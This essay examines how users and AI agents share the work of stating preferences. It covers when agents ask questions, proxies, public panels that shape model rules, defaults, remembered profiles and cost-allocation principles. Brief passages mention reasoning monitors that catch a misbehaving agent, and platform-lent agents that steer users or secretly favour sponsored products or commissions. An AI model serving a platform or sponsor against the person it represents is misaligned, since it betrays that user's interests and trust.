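The legible model makes six fewer hidden mistakes but leaves her with 26 more answers to redo. It is better only if a hidden mistake is more than about four times as bad for her as redoing an answer, which is probably true for a nonrefundable flight but not for a restaurant suggestion. This comparison assumes that she checks every answer. If she approved everything unread, she would get twice as many mistakes from the legible model as from the other one.

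Using a separate translator replaces this loss of accuracy with a computing cost, since one model has to solve the problem and another has to write it up. The monitorability tax is itself a computing cost. Suppose a large model writes 2,000 tokens at €10 per million, and a smaller one needs 20,000 tokens at €2 per million to do equally well. The answer costs 2 cents from the large model and 4 cents from the smaller one. Even if the smaller model writes twice as fast, the user waits five times as long.

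Whoever buys the tokens pays those 2 extra cents first and may pass them on. Developers pay for the extra training and may lose sales when a rival's less readable model scores higher on a benchmark.

The people who pay for longer reasoning often can't read it. Emmons and colleagues could test only models whose full reasoning they had access to, because some products show users just a summary. When users see only a summary, the extra text mainly helps the developer's monitor, and so benefits the people a misbehaving agent might harm. A customer comparing two agents that book flights equally well has little reason to choose the slower, more expensive one just because its developer can follow its reasoning more easily, even if everyone would be safer if all customers chose it.

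## Systems that ask questions instead of waiting for instructions

The woman booking the trip to Lisbon would not have needed to read her agent's reasoning if the agent had first asked whether anyone in the party had trouble walking. But every question takes some of the user's time, so an agent also needs a rule for when not to ask.

### When a question is worth asking

The usual rule from decision theory is that an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer is larger than the burden of asking. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of misreading a request, and redoing the work after a misreading would take 40 minutes. Acting without asking then loses an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, which a question that settles the matter would prevent. A user who can answer it in two minutes saves a net ten minutes on average. A user who needs 15 minutes, perhaps because she has to phone her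 father to find out, would lose a net three minutes on average, so the agent should make its best guess instead.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this rule into a procedure. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out how good its best action would be on those probabilities, then imagines the possible answers to a question and works out how good its best action would be after each one. This gives

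net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now − c

where c is the cost of one question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a value above zero. A question is worth something only if an answer could change what the agent does. If it would book the same flight whatever she said about luggage, it has no reason to ask about luggage.

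The agent has to estimate the value of its questions, and its estimates can be too high. In one series of tests, Dong and colleagues' method beat the best alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05 points or less, but fell behind at 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20 it averaged −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

Dong and colleagues charge the same fixed amount for every question, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. People differ in how long they take to answer, so the decision depends on whose cost the agent counts:

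| Whose cost counts | Minutes per question | Decision if the answer is worth 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A user who knows the answer | 2 | Ask |
| A user who has to find out | 15 | Don't ask |
| The average user, if one in ten has to find out | 3.3 | Ask everyone |
| The developer, who pays only for computation | Almost none | Ask, along with anything else that might help |

If the agent uses the average, nine users in ten gain ten minutes and the tenth loses three. If the tenth user is slow because she types with difficulty or reads in a second language, she loses every time.

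Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who loses the 40 minutes. If the agent can redo the work by itself and the user needs only five minutes to explain the mistake, her expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so a two-minute question isn't worth her time. The developer, who pays for the repeated work, might still want the agent to ask. In the Lisbon booking, most of the loss fell on the father, so an agent that counted only the daughter's time would have undervalued the question about walking.

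### Letting a model choose the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced open-ended questioning by a language model as a way to find out what someone wants. Earlier systems had either picked examples for people to label or left them to write their own instructions. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask whatever would be most informative, taking account of the answers so far. They describe the goal as minimising

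α × (effort of specifying) + β × (disagreement between the model's choices and the person's)

where α and β set how much each part matters.

The researchers tested this on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. The 388 participants had five minutes to answer the model's questions, label examples or write a description of what they wanted. The participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each person's answers.

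The model's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three subjects, although the study had too few participants to be sure of the result for the loaf of bread. People found answering questions about as mentally demanding as writing a description, or less so.

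One reason for the advantage is that people overestimate how much their own descriptions cover. Participants who had described their taste in articles rated their descriptions' coverage at an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, but only 3.9 after seeing the articles they had to judge. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

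Yes-or-no questions may have another advantage, since they don't ask people to explain their tastes. Some of the model's open-ended questions did, such as one asking why a hobby captivated someone. In the poster experiment, explaining their tastes led some of the women to choose differently. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to the model changed people's later judgments, but they compared only the share of people who said yes to each case, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

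Language models can be poor at choosing informative questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, therefore used a statistical model to choose the questions. This model tracks the uncertainty about a person's preferences and picks the comparison expected to reduce that uncertainty most. In a test on news articles, with about 40 people per method, this approach outperformed methods that relied on a language model alone.

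But learning more about a person doesn't always help her. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller which airlines she likes would reveal something about her without helping the agent choose, while asking when she has to arrive could settle the choice.

CLEAT teaches an agent to tell such questions apart. During training, the agent continues many times from the same point in a conversation, sometimes asking a particular question and sometimes proceeding as it normally would. The question's value is the difference between the average results. If the agent books a suitable flight in seven runs out of ten after asking and in six out of ten otherwise, the question is worth 0.1, not 0.7. The agent learns to predict this difference and asks only when it expects a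 gain. Huang and colleagues keep measuring the difference during training, because a question loses value as the agent gets better at guessing and gains value as the agent gets better at using the answer.

With a small model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. All the users were simulated. The value of a question accounted for the user's time only in tests that penalized using it, so in the other tests the agent could learn to ask questions even when the gain was very small.

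### Fewer questions and better ones

An agent can waste a question by asking for something the user cannot know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent tried to fix the bugs. They rewarded questions that did not repeat what the incomplete report already covered, were specific to the bug, could be answered from the complete report, and asked for the kinds of information that most affect whether a fix succeeds.

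| Who asked | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The test used 250 reports, so CLARITI's lead over the much larger GPT-5 amounts to three faults, which is close to a tie. Its real advantage was asking two fewer questions per report. The user was again simulated and answered from the complete report. A person would often have had to look things up, so answering five questions might take more effort than the test suggests.

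Only about 37% of either model's questions asked for missing information that the complete report could supply, or roughly one of CLARITI's three questions and two of GPT-5's five. A user can share the error message on her screen, but she probably can't describe the order in which the program's internal parts run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the share of faults fixed fell to 24.4%, barely more than with no questions. They think unanswerable questions waste the user's time and clutter the information the agent works from.

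Agents also ask for things they already know. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted, by Li and colleagues' count. Simply counting questions treats a needless one and a necessary one as equally costly, so Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge more for bad questions:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

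Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10, both scored by a language model. A clear question about something the agent needs, with r = 18 and v = 9, has an estimated effort of 1.2. A muddled request to confirm what the user has already said, with r = 8 and v = 1, has an estimated effort of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues also showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, people's judgments of which conversation took more effort matched the formula 75% of the time.

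Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to between one and three questions per task in simulated customer service and shopping. The limits cut attention cost by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the user. On average, the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 100-point scales. The break-even value is

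(49.4 − 44.7) / (29.5 − 13.7) ≈ 0.3

People who would give up more than 0.3 points of task score to save a point of attention are better off with the limit, and everyone else is better off without it. A developer who sets one limit for everybody makes that choice for them, while an adjustable setting would let each user decide.

A limit doesn't make an agent ask the right questions, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step. Before asking a question, the agent checks it against a record of the user's earlier answers and what it has already looked up. This cut the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss in task score. It also used about 15,000 extra tokens per session, or 3 cents at €2 per million tokens, which is worth spending to spare someone even one pointless question.

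Simulated users never get tired of typing, and the earlier shopping experiments showed that they can give misleading results. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained their assistant on simulated users but tested it with 76 people. In training, they removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the assistant for the share of them it recovered with a limited number of questions. In the test, participants described a photograph and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping when they liked. The assistant then generated an image to match. Every participant used both the trained assistant and the original model.

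With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the original model, and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. Their answers also improved the image's match to the photograph about twice as much, though both improvements were small. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more text in total. A slow typist could therefore take longer with the trained assistant, even though it saved time on average.

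Participants chose when to stop, so they may have answered fewer questions because they had said enough or because the longer questions wore them out. Pranav M R and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, but they did not measure how tiring people found the questions. The task was also easier in one respect than most requests, because participants could look at the photograph for answers, while someone deciding what she wants from a holiday has nothing like that to consult.

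### What people stop checking

Even a well-aimed question can affect how carefully people read the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as renting a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference left open. The assistant asked half of the participants about two of the open preferences before it answered, and gave the other half an answer straight away.

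The researchers had prepared the answers in advance. Each participant received three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. In one scenario, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether she wanted to install it herself. A faulty answer would recommend a lock that she could install herself but that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing them with the answer.

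| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the assistant followed the preferences of the people it had questioned, while the other group got options picked at random. The people who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on taste. But they also accepted more answers that broke a requirement and felt less need to double-check.

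These people were especially likely to miss mistakes close to what the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part it had not covered. In their requests for changes, they pointed out 23% of the mistakes in covered parts and 37% of those in uncovered parts. People who got no questions accepted 39% of answers with mistakes, not far below the 43%, so most of the added risk seems to lie in the parts the questions covered.

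Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering a question about installation and seeing the answer reflected in the plan may make everything about installation feel settled, including the delivery date. Or people may read a paragraph less critically because it suits them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and familiarity with the topic may also have made reading faster. General trust in the assistant did not measurably differ between the groups, so answering questions doesn't seem to have convinced people that it was more reliable overall. People who had answered questions opened the sources and pointed out a mistake less often, but neither difference was clear.

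The rule for when to ask leaves this effect out. To include it, suppose that one answer in ten contains some other fault, and that being asked a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept it, as in the experiment. If a missed fault costs L minutes, the question has an extra cost of

0.1 × 0.13 × L = 0.013L

The two-minute question from the earlier example gained ten minutes. A missed fault would have to waste about 770 minutes (nearly 13 hours) to cancel that gain. But a question that gained only one minute would stop being worthwhile if a missed fault wasted 77 minutes. An agent should therefore ask about things it is likely to get badly wrong, but a run of minor questions before an expensive booking could do more harm than good.

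The woman in the Lisbon example had told her agent about the bag, and it found her a fare that included one. That may have made her feel the matter was settled when she approved the flight. She was also in a harder position than the participants, who had their requirements in front of them, because she had never written hers down.

Zheng and colleagues propose that systems most carefully check the parts of their work they asked the user about, since users are likely to check those parts least. This would use computation instead of the user's attention. They also suggest asking people afterwards to compare the answer with their requirements, but users could start clicking through frequent reminders without reading them, as they do with permission prompts.

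The size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain. Participants didn't have to live with the flat or the lock, and people may read more carefully when they do. On the other hand, the planted mistakes were fairly visible. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

### Privacy as a cost of being asked

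Answering a system's questions can also compromise a person's privacy. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive details such as medical symptoms, and argue that people should be able to decline a question. Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that even a little information about someone can reveal broader personal traits, so a user may disclose more than she realises.

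The rule can account for reluctance to disclose an answer if people can say roughly how much they mind. If a question is worth 12 minutes and takes two to answer, it isn't worth asking someone who would give up more than ten minutes to avoid disclosing the answer. An agent can't know this in advance, and two people with the same request may feel very differently. Even a simple question could have left the food-assistance applicant, who would have phoned rather than type in a case number, waiting in a telephone queue.

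Sometimes the person who answers reveals someone else's information. If the agent asks about health problems, the daughter may mention her father's diagnosis to save herself some trouble, and he has no say in it. The agent could instead ask whether everyone can manage a 15-minute walk between flights. She could answer in one word, and that would be enough for the agent to choose a connection.

Zhang and colleagues' agent keeps every reply word for word during a session to avoid repeating itself. If a company kept those replies for the next trip, the daughter would not have to answer the question about walking again, but the company would have a lasting record of how well her father can walk.

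## Proxies, panels and defaults that speak for many people

If a company kept the daughter's answer about walking, it could use that answer on the next trip instead of asking her again. A software proxy can also answer for a user, turning one short description into hundreds of answers. A panel of strangers can help decide how a model treats everybody, and a developer can choose what happens when a user says nothing. All of these spare people work, but someone still has to notice when they get a person's preferences wrong.

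### Describing what you want in combination

Preferences over bundles of goods are hard to state because the value of one item depends on the others. A digital pencil is worth little to someone without a tablet, and a second scooter adds little to the first. The number of bundles also doubles with each new item, so six items make 64 bundles and 20 make more than a million. A student choosing five courses out of 25 has 53,130 combinations.

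Auctions can use proxies to avoid asking about every bundle. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, adapted a design from 2004 that works in rounds:

1. Each proxy gives the auctioneer a list of bundles with the value its person puts on each.
2. The auctioneer finds the division of the goods that is worth most according to these lists, and sets prices to match.
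3. If a person would prefer a different bundle at those prices, her proxy asks her more questions and extends its list. The rounds continue until everyone is satisfied.

An unlisted bundle counts as worth the same as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. If a proxy has listed only a tablet, at $200, a tablet with a pencil also counts as worth $200 until the proxy learns otherwise.

The older proxy learns by asking a person to price a bundle, then to price it again with one item removed, and so on. The best language-model proxy began with one open question about what the person wanted, then estimated the value of every bundle the person had not priced. It lowered its estimates by 25% to keep the person from overpaying. The older proxy needed ten interactions per person to reach 75% of the greatest possible total value, while the language-model proxy needed two. A language model that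 chose the questions without estimating any values also needed about ten, so the reduction came from the estimates.

An open question takes longer to answer than a request for a price, so a fivefold cut in interactions is a smaller cut in effort. GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also ran their proxies, which may have made the bidders easier to guess. Guessing helped less with learning a bidder's exact values, which the older proxy did about ten interactions sooner than a hybrid of the two methods.

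*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to university courses. Some business schools, including Wharton, ask students to score each course and adjust the scores for pairs that go well or badly together. In an earlier lab study, students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes made mistakes. The paper's method lets each student add one paragraph, which might say that she wants her classes close together so that she has a day off. A language model then answers about 300 questions on her behalf about which of two schedules she would prefer. A separate statistical model learns from these answers and picks the schedule it predicts she will value most.

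The paragraph raised the value of the average student's schedule by 19.3% over what her numbers alone would have got her. An existing method in which students answer 20 such questions themselves raised it by 14.2%. But 26% of students ended up with a worse schedule than their numbers would have given them. The proxy chose the schedule that the student really preferred only about 72% of the time. To find out how much accuracy matters, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that made mistakes at random:

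| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

A proxy that is right 55% of the time is therefore worse than no proxy, at least with the settings tested. The real language model was right slightly more often than the program in the top row but gained less, perhaps because its mistakes followed a pattern. If it misreads "close together" once, it may get every question about free days wrong.

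These students were simulated too. A language model wrote each paragraph from the student's true values, whereas real people overestimate how much their descriptions cover. Every course also had unlimited places, so students didn't compete for them.

A student would have trouble noticing a proxy's mistake. The five courses she got may look reasonable, and she sees neither the better set she missed nor the 300 answers. The university could check more easily by asking each student ten of the same questions and comparing her answers with the proxy's. Ten answers are too few to judge the proxy's accuracy for one student, but 5,000 answers from 500 students would show whether it matched them closer to 72% or 55% of the time. Running the proxy costs little by comparison, about 40 cents per student for 200,000 tokens at €2 per million.

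### When everyone sends an agent

An agent in a market has to bargain for the person it represents as well as describe what she wants. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) that it may get her preferences wrong because she can't state them fully or because it misinterprets what she stated. They expect agents to appear first in markets where people already use human agents or large matching platforms, such as property and job search. They also expect adoption to depend on how complex people's preferences are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the size of the windows.

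The chapter makes an economic argument and doesn't report an experiment, and it leaves open who would gain overall. Customers should gain where companies now profit from their mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract for how much they call. But being legible can also cost a customer money, because an agent that reveals exactly how much she wants something helps the seller charge her more. A good agent would therefore withhold some of this information.

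Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues compare a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for the user across many sites, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent takes little effort to set up and may have better information about the platform, but it can steer people towards whatever suits the platform. A user's own agent is likely to represent them more faithfully, but they have to pay for it and maintain it, and platforms may restrict its access. People with the least time or money would then tend to rely on agents that also serve the platform's interests.

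Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence of what a better agent is worth. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents, each with a $100 budget, then traded with one another without ever going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

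Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, although only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

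The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. More careful instructions might not have helped, because telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what sellers had initially asked for.

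The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading among colleagues, so the sums may not carry over to other markets, though people there would probably also find it hard to notice a bad deal. Anthropic could see that the bike had sold for too little because the same bike had sold for more in another run, but an ordinary seller sees only one price. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* adds that a customer can't tell whether her agent is favouring sponsored products. A regulator or consumer group could find out by sending different agents to trade for the same goods.

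Some mistakes are easier to see. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he discovered when he came to collect it. The agent had judged his taste correctly and lacked only the fact that he already had that snowboard, which he could have supplied in a second if it had asked.

### Panels that shape a model for everyone

A panel is a small group of people who do some work on behalf of everyone else. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the best-known early example, a 2023 exercise in which researchers asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and, after 30 votes, could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and anything irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275 statements.

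To choose among them, they sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and scored each statement by

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 99% of one group and 70% of the other scores 0.69 and fails, while one supported by 86% of both scores 0.74 and passes. This protects a group from a majority that strongly disagrees with it, but only if the group's members vote alike. People who can't walk far probably differ in their opinions about chatbots, so they would not form a separate group.

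The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's existing list of principles, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and included a principle that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically mention. The model trained on the public's list did about as well as the other at maths and language, and it relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas of a bias test, including disability. The accessibility principle plausibly contributed to the disability result, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

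The researchers meant the panel to represent American adults by age, sex, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers easier to use but excluded many of the people who find AI systems hardest to instruct. The paper's main text gives the pay of the raters who later compared the models (at least $15.50 an hour) but not the panel's.

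OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English. OpenAI does not say in its account whether it paid them.

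Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, the long document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's training on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

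OpenAI's researchers, and separately a model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. This changed the rules, but the published account does not measure whether the models then behaved differently. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, who were best able to say whether it had understood their views.

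In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected reasons as well as rankings, using criteria for judging each answer that the same participants had rated or written. One version keeps all the usable criteria, an average of about 15 per request. A shorter version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include Islamic context and another was to leave out religious commentary. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views, and that some people are better than others at putting what they want into words.

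Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Averaging removes some of the noise in people's choices, which explains part of the gap, but a panel can still describe a crowd fairly well and many of its members badly. The researchers used the criteria to compare existing models and did not train a new one.

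Including more people doesn't by itself solve this problem. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and 36% put helping people with disabilities among their top three hopes. A developer can learn from this that the subject matters to people, but not that an agent should ask about stairs. A panel of 1,000 might produce that rule, but a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about ten members on it, and one of them would have to think of suggesting it.

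A panel's members are unlikely to learn of their mistakes, because their work ends before anyone uses the model. Users may notice odd behaviour without knowing that a rule caused it, though they are more likely to make the connection if the rules are public. In describing its approach, OpenAI presents the Spec partly as something outsiders can criticise. According to Lawfare, however, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind. Developers could also recall some of the panel to judge the finished model. This is practical, since Hitzig and colleagues persuaded 685 of the original participants to come back.

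### Defaults and remembered profiles

Whatever a panel recommends, most users will get the developer's default, which is what the system does unless they ask for something else. OpenAI calls defaults "powerful" and accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, so it lets people customise its models.

People who are happy with a default don't have to do anything. Everyone else has to realise that the system made a choice, find out that they can change it, and work out how. These learning and compliance costs fall on whoever differs most from the person the developer had in mind. Under automatic enrolment in Wisconsin, people who didn't want the insurance likewise had to opt out.

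Some wrong defaults are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 customers can't manage a short connection. If the agent books the cheapest flight by default, those 100 have to know to mention this, and some will realize it only during the trip. If the agent instead allows at least 90 minutes between flights, the other 900 may see a higher fare. Some will pay more without thinking about it, but the fare is visible before they pay, so anyone who minds can ask for a cheaper flight.

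The developer can look for signs of a bad default by measuring how often people change it. A low rate could mean that the default suits nearly everyone, or that few people can find the setting, as with the blind Facebook users who rarely reported posts. Asking a sample of users what they would have chosen would show which explanation is right.

A remembered profile is a default for one person, which can include what she told the system and what the system inferred about her. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices a buyer's liking for parks and large windows before she has mentioned either. This would save her from explaining a taste she may not have known she had. The same kind of inference could also work against her. They warn that a company might guess from someone's vitamin purchases that she is pregnant, and that an employer might then offer her a lower salary.

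Profiles also go out of date. If the daughter's profile says "avoid long walks", it will help on the next trip with her father. But when she travels alone for work, the agent may leave out the fast connection she would have chosen, and she can't object because she never saw it. Each later booking then repeats the error, and her acceptance of those bookings may look like confirmation of the profile.

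She could catch it if the agent told her which remembered facts had affected the result, for example: "I left out connections under 90 minutes because of your trip to Lisbon." She could read that in a few seconds and correct it in a few words. A page of stored preferences in the settings menu would in theory give her the same control, but she would have to go looking for a mistake she has no reason to suspect.

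Her father can't check the record, because it is in her account. If his knee gets worse, the agent will keep booking the walks he could manage last year until she remembers to tell it.

A profile also makes it harder for a user to leave a platform. If the profile belongs to the platform's own agent, she has to explain all her preferences again at once when she switches to another. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent of her own could carry one memory from site to site. She would then have only one record to keep up to date, but she would be trusting one company with all of it.

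## Which side should do the translating

The daughter could keep a record of her preferences herself or leave that work to a company and its agent. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have proposed principles for dividing this kind of work, mostly with people in mind. All of these principles are hard to apply to a novice who leaves something important out of a request. Suppose the daughter had never used an agent before the Lisbon trip, and she didn't mention her father's difficulty with walking because she had no idea the agent needed to know.

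### The least effort between them

People in conversation share the work of making themselves understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated pairs of students on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, had to get the other to arrange the figures in the director's order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". Listeners also helped by suggesting a detail and asking the director to confirm it, which they did for 37% of the figures in the first round and 2% in the last.

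Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort. A speaker may knowingly start with an inadequate description because he is short of time, a full one would be hard to follow, or he doesn't know what the listener will accept. The listener then identifies the problem as precisely as she can, for example by asking "Kind of standing up?" rather than "What?".

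The novice didn't know what the agent would need, so by this principle she was right to send a short request, and the agent should have asked a specific question about walking instead of "Anything else?".

But the principle is about the total effort, not who makes it, and it leaves out the father, who took no part in the conversation. It also works badly when one side can't interrupt. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners sometimes pretend to understand to avoid looking incompetent, and that an army private can't question an officer as an equal would. A novice facing a prompt with only "allow" and "deny" buttons is in much the same position as the private.

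### When either side can hold back

Students in an experiment have every reason to cooperate. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, ask what happens when explaining and listening both take effort and each party decides how much to make. The sender explains with effort x, the receiver pays attention with effort y, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the message gets through is

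p = xy

If either side does nothing, the other's effort is wasted. The sender pays a private cost S(x) and the receiver pays R(y). With probability α, the sender's proposal is good for the receiver. If the receiver acts only on proposals that he has understood and found to be good, the sender gains s and the receiver gains r each time this happens. Each side raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brought in:

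S′(x) = yαs and R′(y) = xαr

Neither side counts what its effort is worth to the other, so both tend to do too little.

A worked example shows how one side's difficulty affects the other. If the costs are ax³/3 and by³/3, where a and b measure how hard the work is for each side, the solution is

p = (αs/a) × (αr/b)

Suppose the first ratio is 0.8 for an experienced user and the second is 0.5 for the developer whose model reads her request. The message gets through 40% of the time. If writing is twice as hard for a novice, the novice's ratio is 0.4 and the chance falls to 20%. The user's effort drops from 0.68 to 0.43, and the developer's drops from 0.58 to 0.46, although its own ratio hasn't changed. A developer decides how much effort to spend on beginners as a group rather than on each user, and it has less reason to spend it if few of their requests succeed. Halving the difficulty for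 either side would double the chance, so it makes sense to help whichever side is easier to help.

Dewatripont and Tirole show that when starting to communicate takes some effort in itself, a small increase in difficulty can also make both sides give up entirely. Opening an account or learning a menu takes this kind of effort.

In this model, a message gets through completely or not at all, but the agent understood part of the novice's request, namely the city, the date and the bag. *Communication and Influence* has a model closer to her case. Talking and listening are again costly, but together they determine how precise the communication is.

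The roles reverse when the agent proposes a flight and the user approves it. She can now say yes without understanding, and she will do so if she trusts the agent enough. Let a good proposal be worth r_H to her and a bad one r_L, which is negative. Approving unread is worthwhile on average when

α > −r_L / (r_H − r_L)

If a good booking is worth €100 to her and a bad one costs her €400, the threshold is 400/500, or 80%. If the agent's reliability is below that, it has to explain its choice or she will refuse. Above 80%, an explanation can only give her a reason to say no, so a developer that mainly wants completed bookings has no reason to provide one. Just above 80%, her average gain from approving unread is close to zero, and she could have done better with a slightly less reliable agent that had to explain itself. A reassuring cue, such as a high advertised success rate, can also raise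 a user's confidence above the threshold.

Dewatripont and Tirole find a possible solution when the sender knows whether the proposal is good. The receiver can treat a missing explanation as a sign that the proposal is bad, so the sender has to explain the good ones. This would help against an agent that hides a commission, but it wouldn't have helped the novice, because her agent didn't know that the flight was bad for her father.

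### The cheapest place to prevent the mistake

Accident law divides costs between people who often never spoke to each other. In *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi (1970) wrote that its goal is to reduce the costs of accidents, and of avoiding them, as much as society fairly can. His best-known proposal is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay. According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, a court applying this test asks which party was best placed to weigh the cost of preventing the accident against the harm and to act on the answer, rather than whether someone should have prevented it.

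One of their cases is a 2003 judgment from Venice. A pupil fell against the glass wall of her school gym and was badly hurt, and the school installed unbreakable glass only afterwards. The court found the school authorities negligent and added that the party best placed to control the risk should bear its cost. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class, much as novices who find an agent too risky can protect themselves only by not using it.

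The developer could probably prevent the father's difficulty with the least effort. Suppose that 10,000 bookings a year include someone who can't walk far. If each customer needs six minutes to discover that she should mention this, together they spend 1,000 hours. The developer could instead spend 100 hours adding a question that appears only when a connection is tight. If 30,000 customers each take ten seconds to answer it, they spend 83 hours, which brings the total to 183. But if the father had also quarrelled with a cousin who was on the same flight, no developer would have thought to ask about it, and the daughter could prevent that problem with the least effort.

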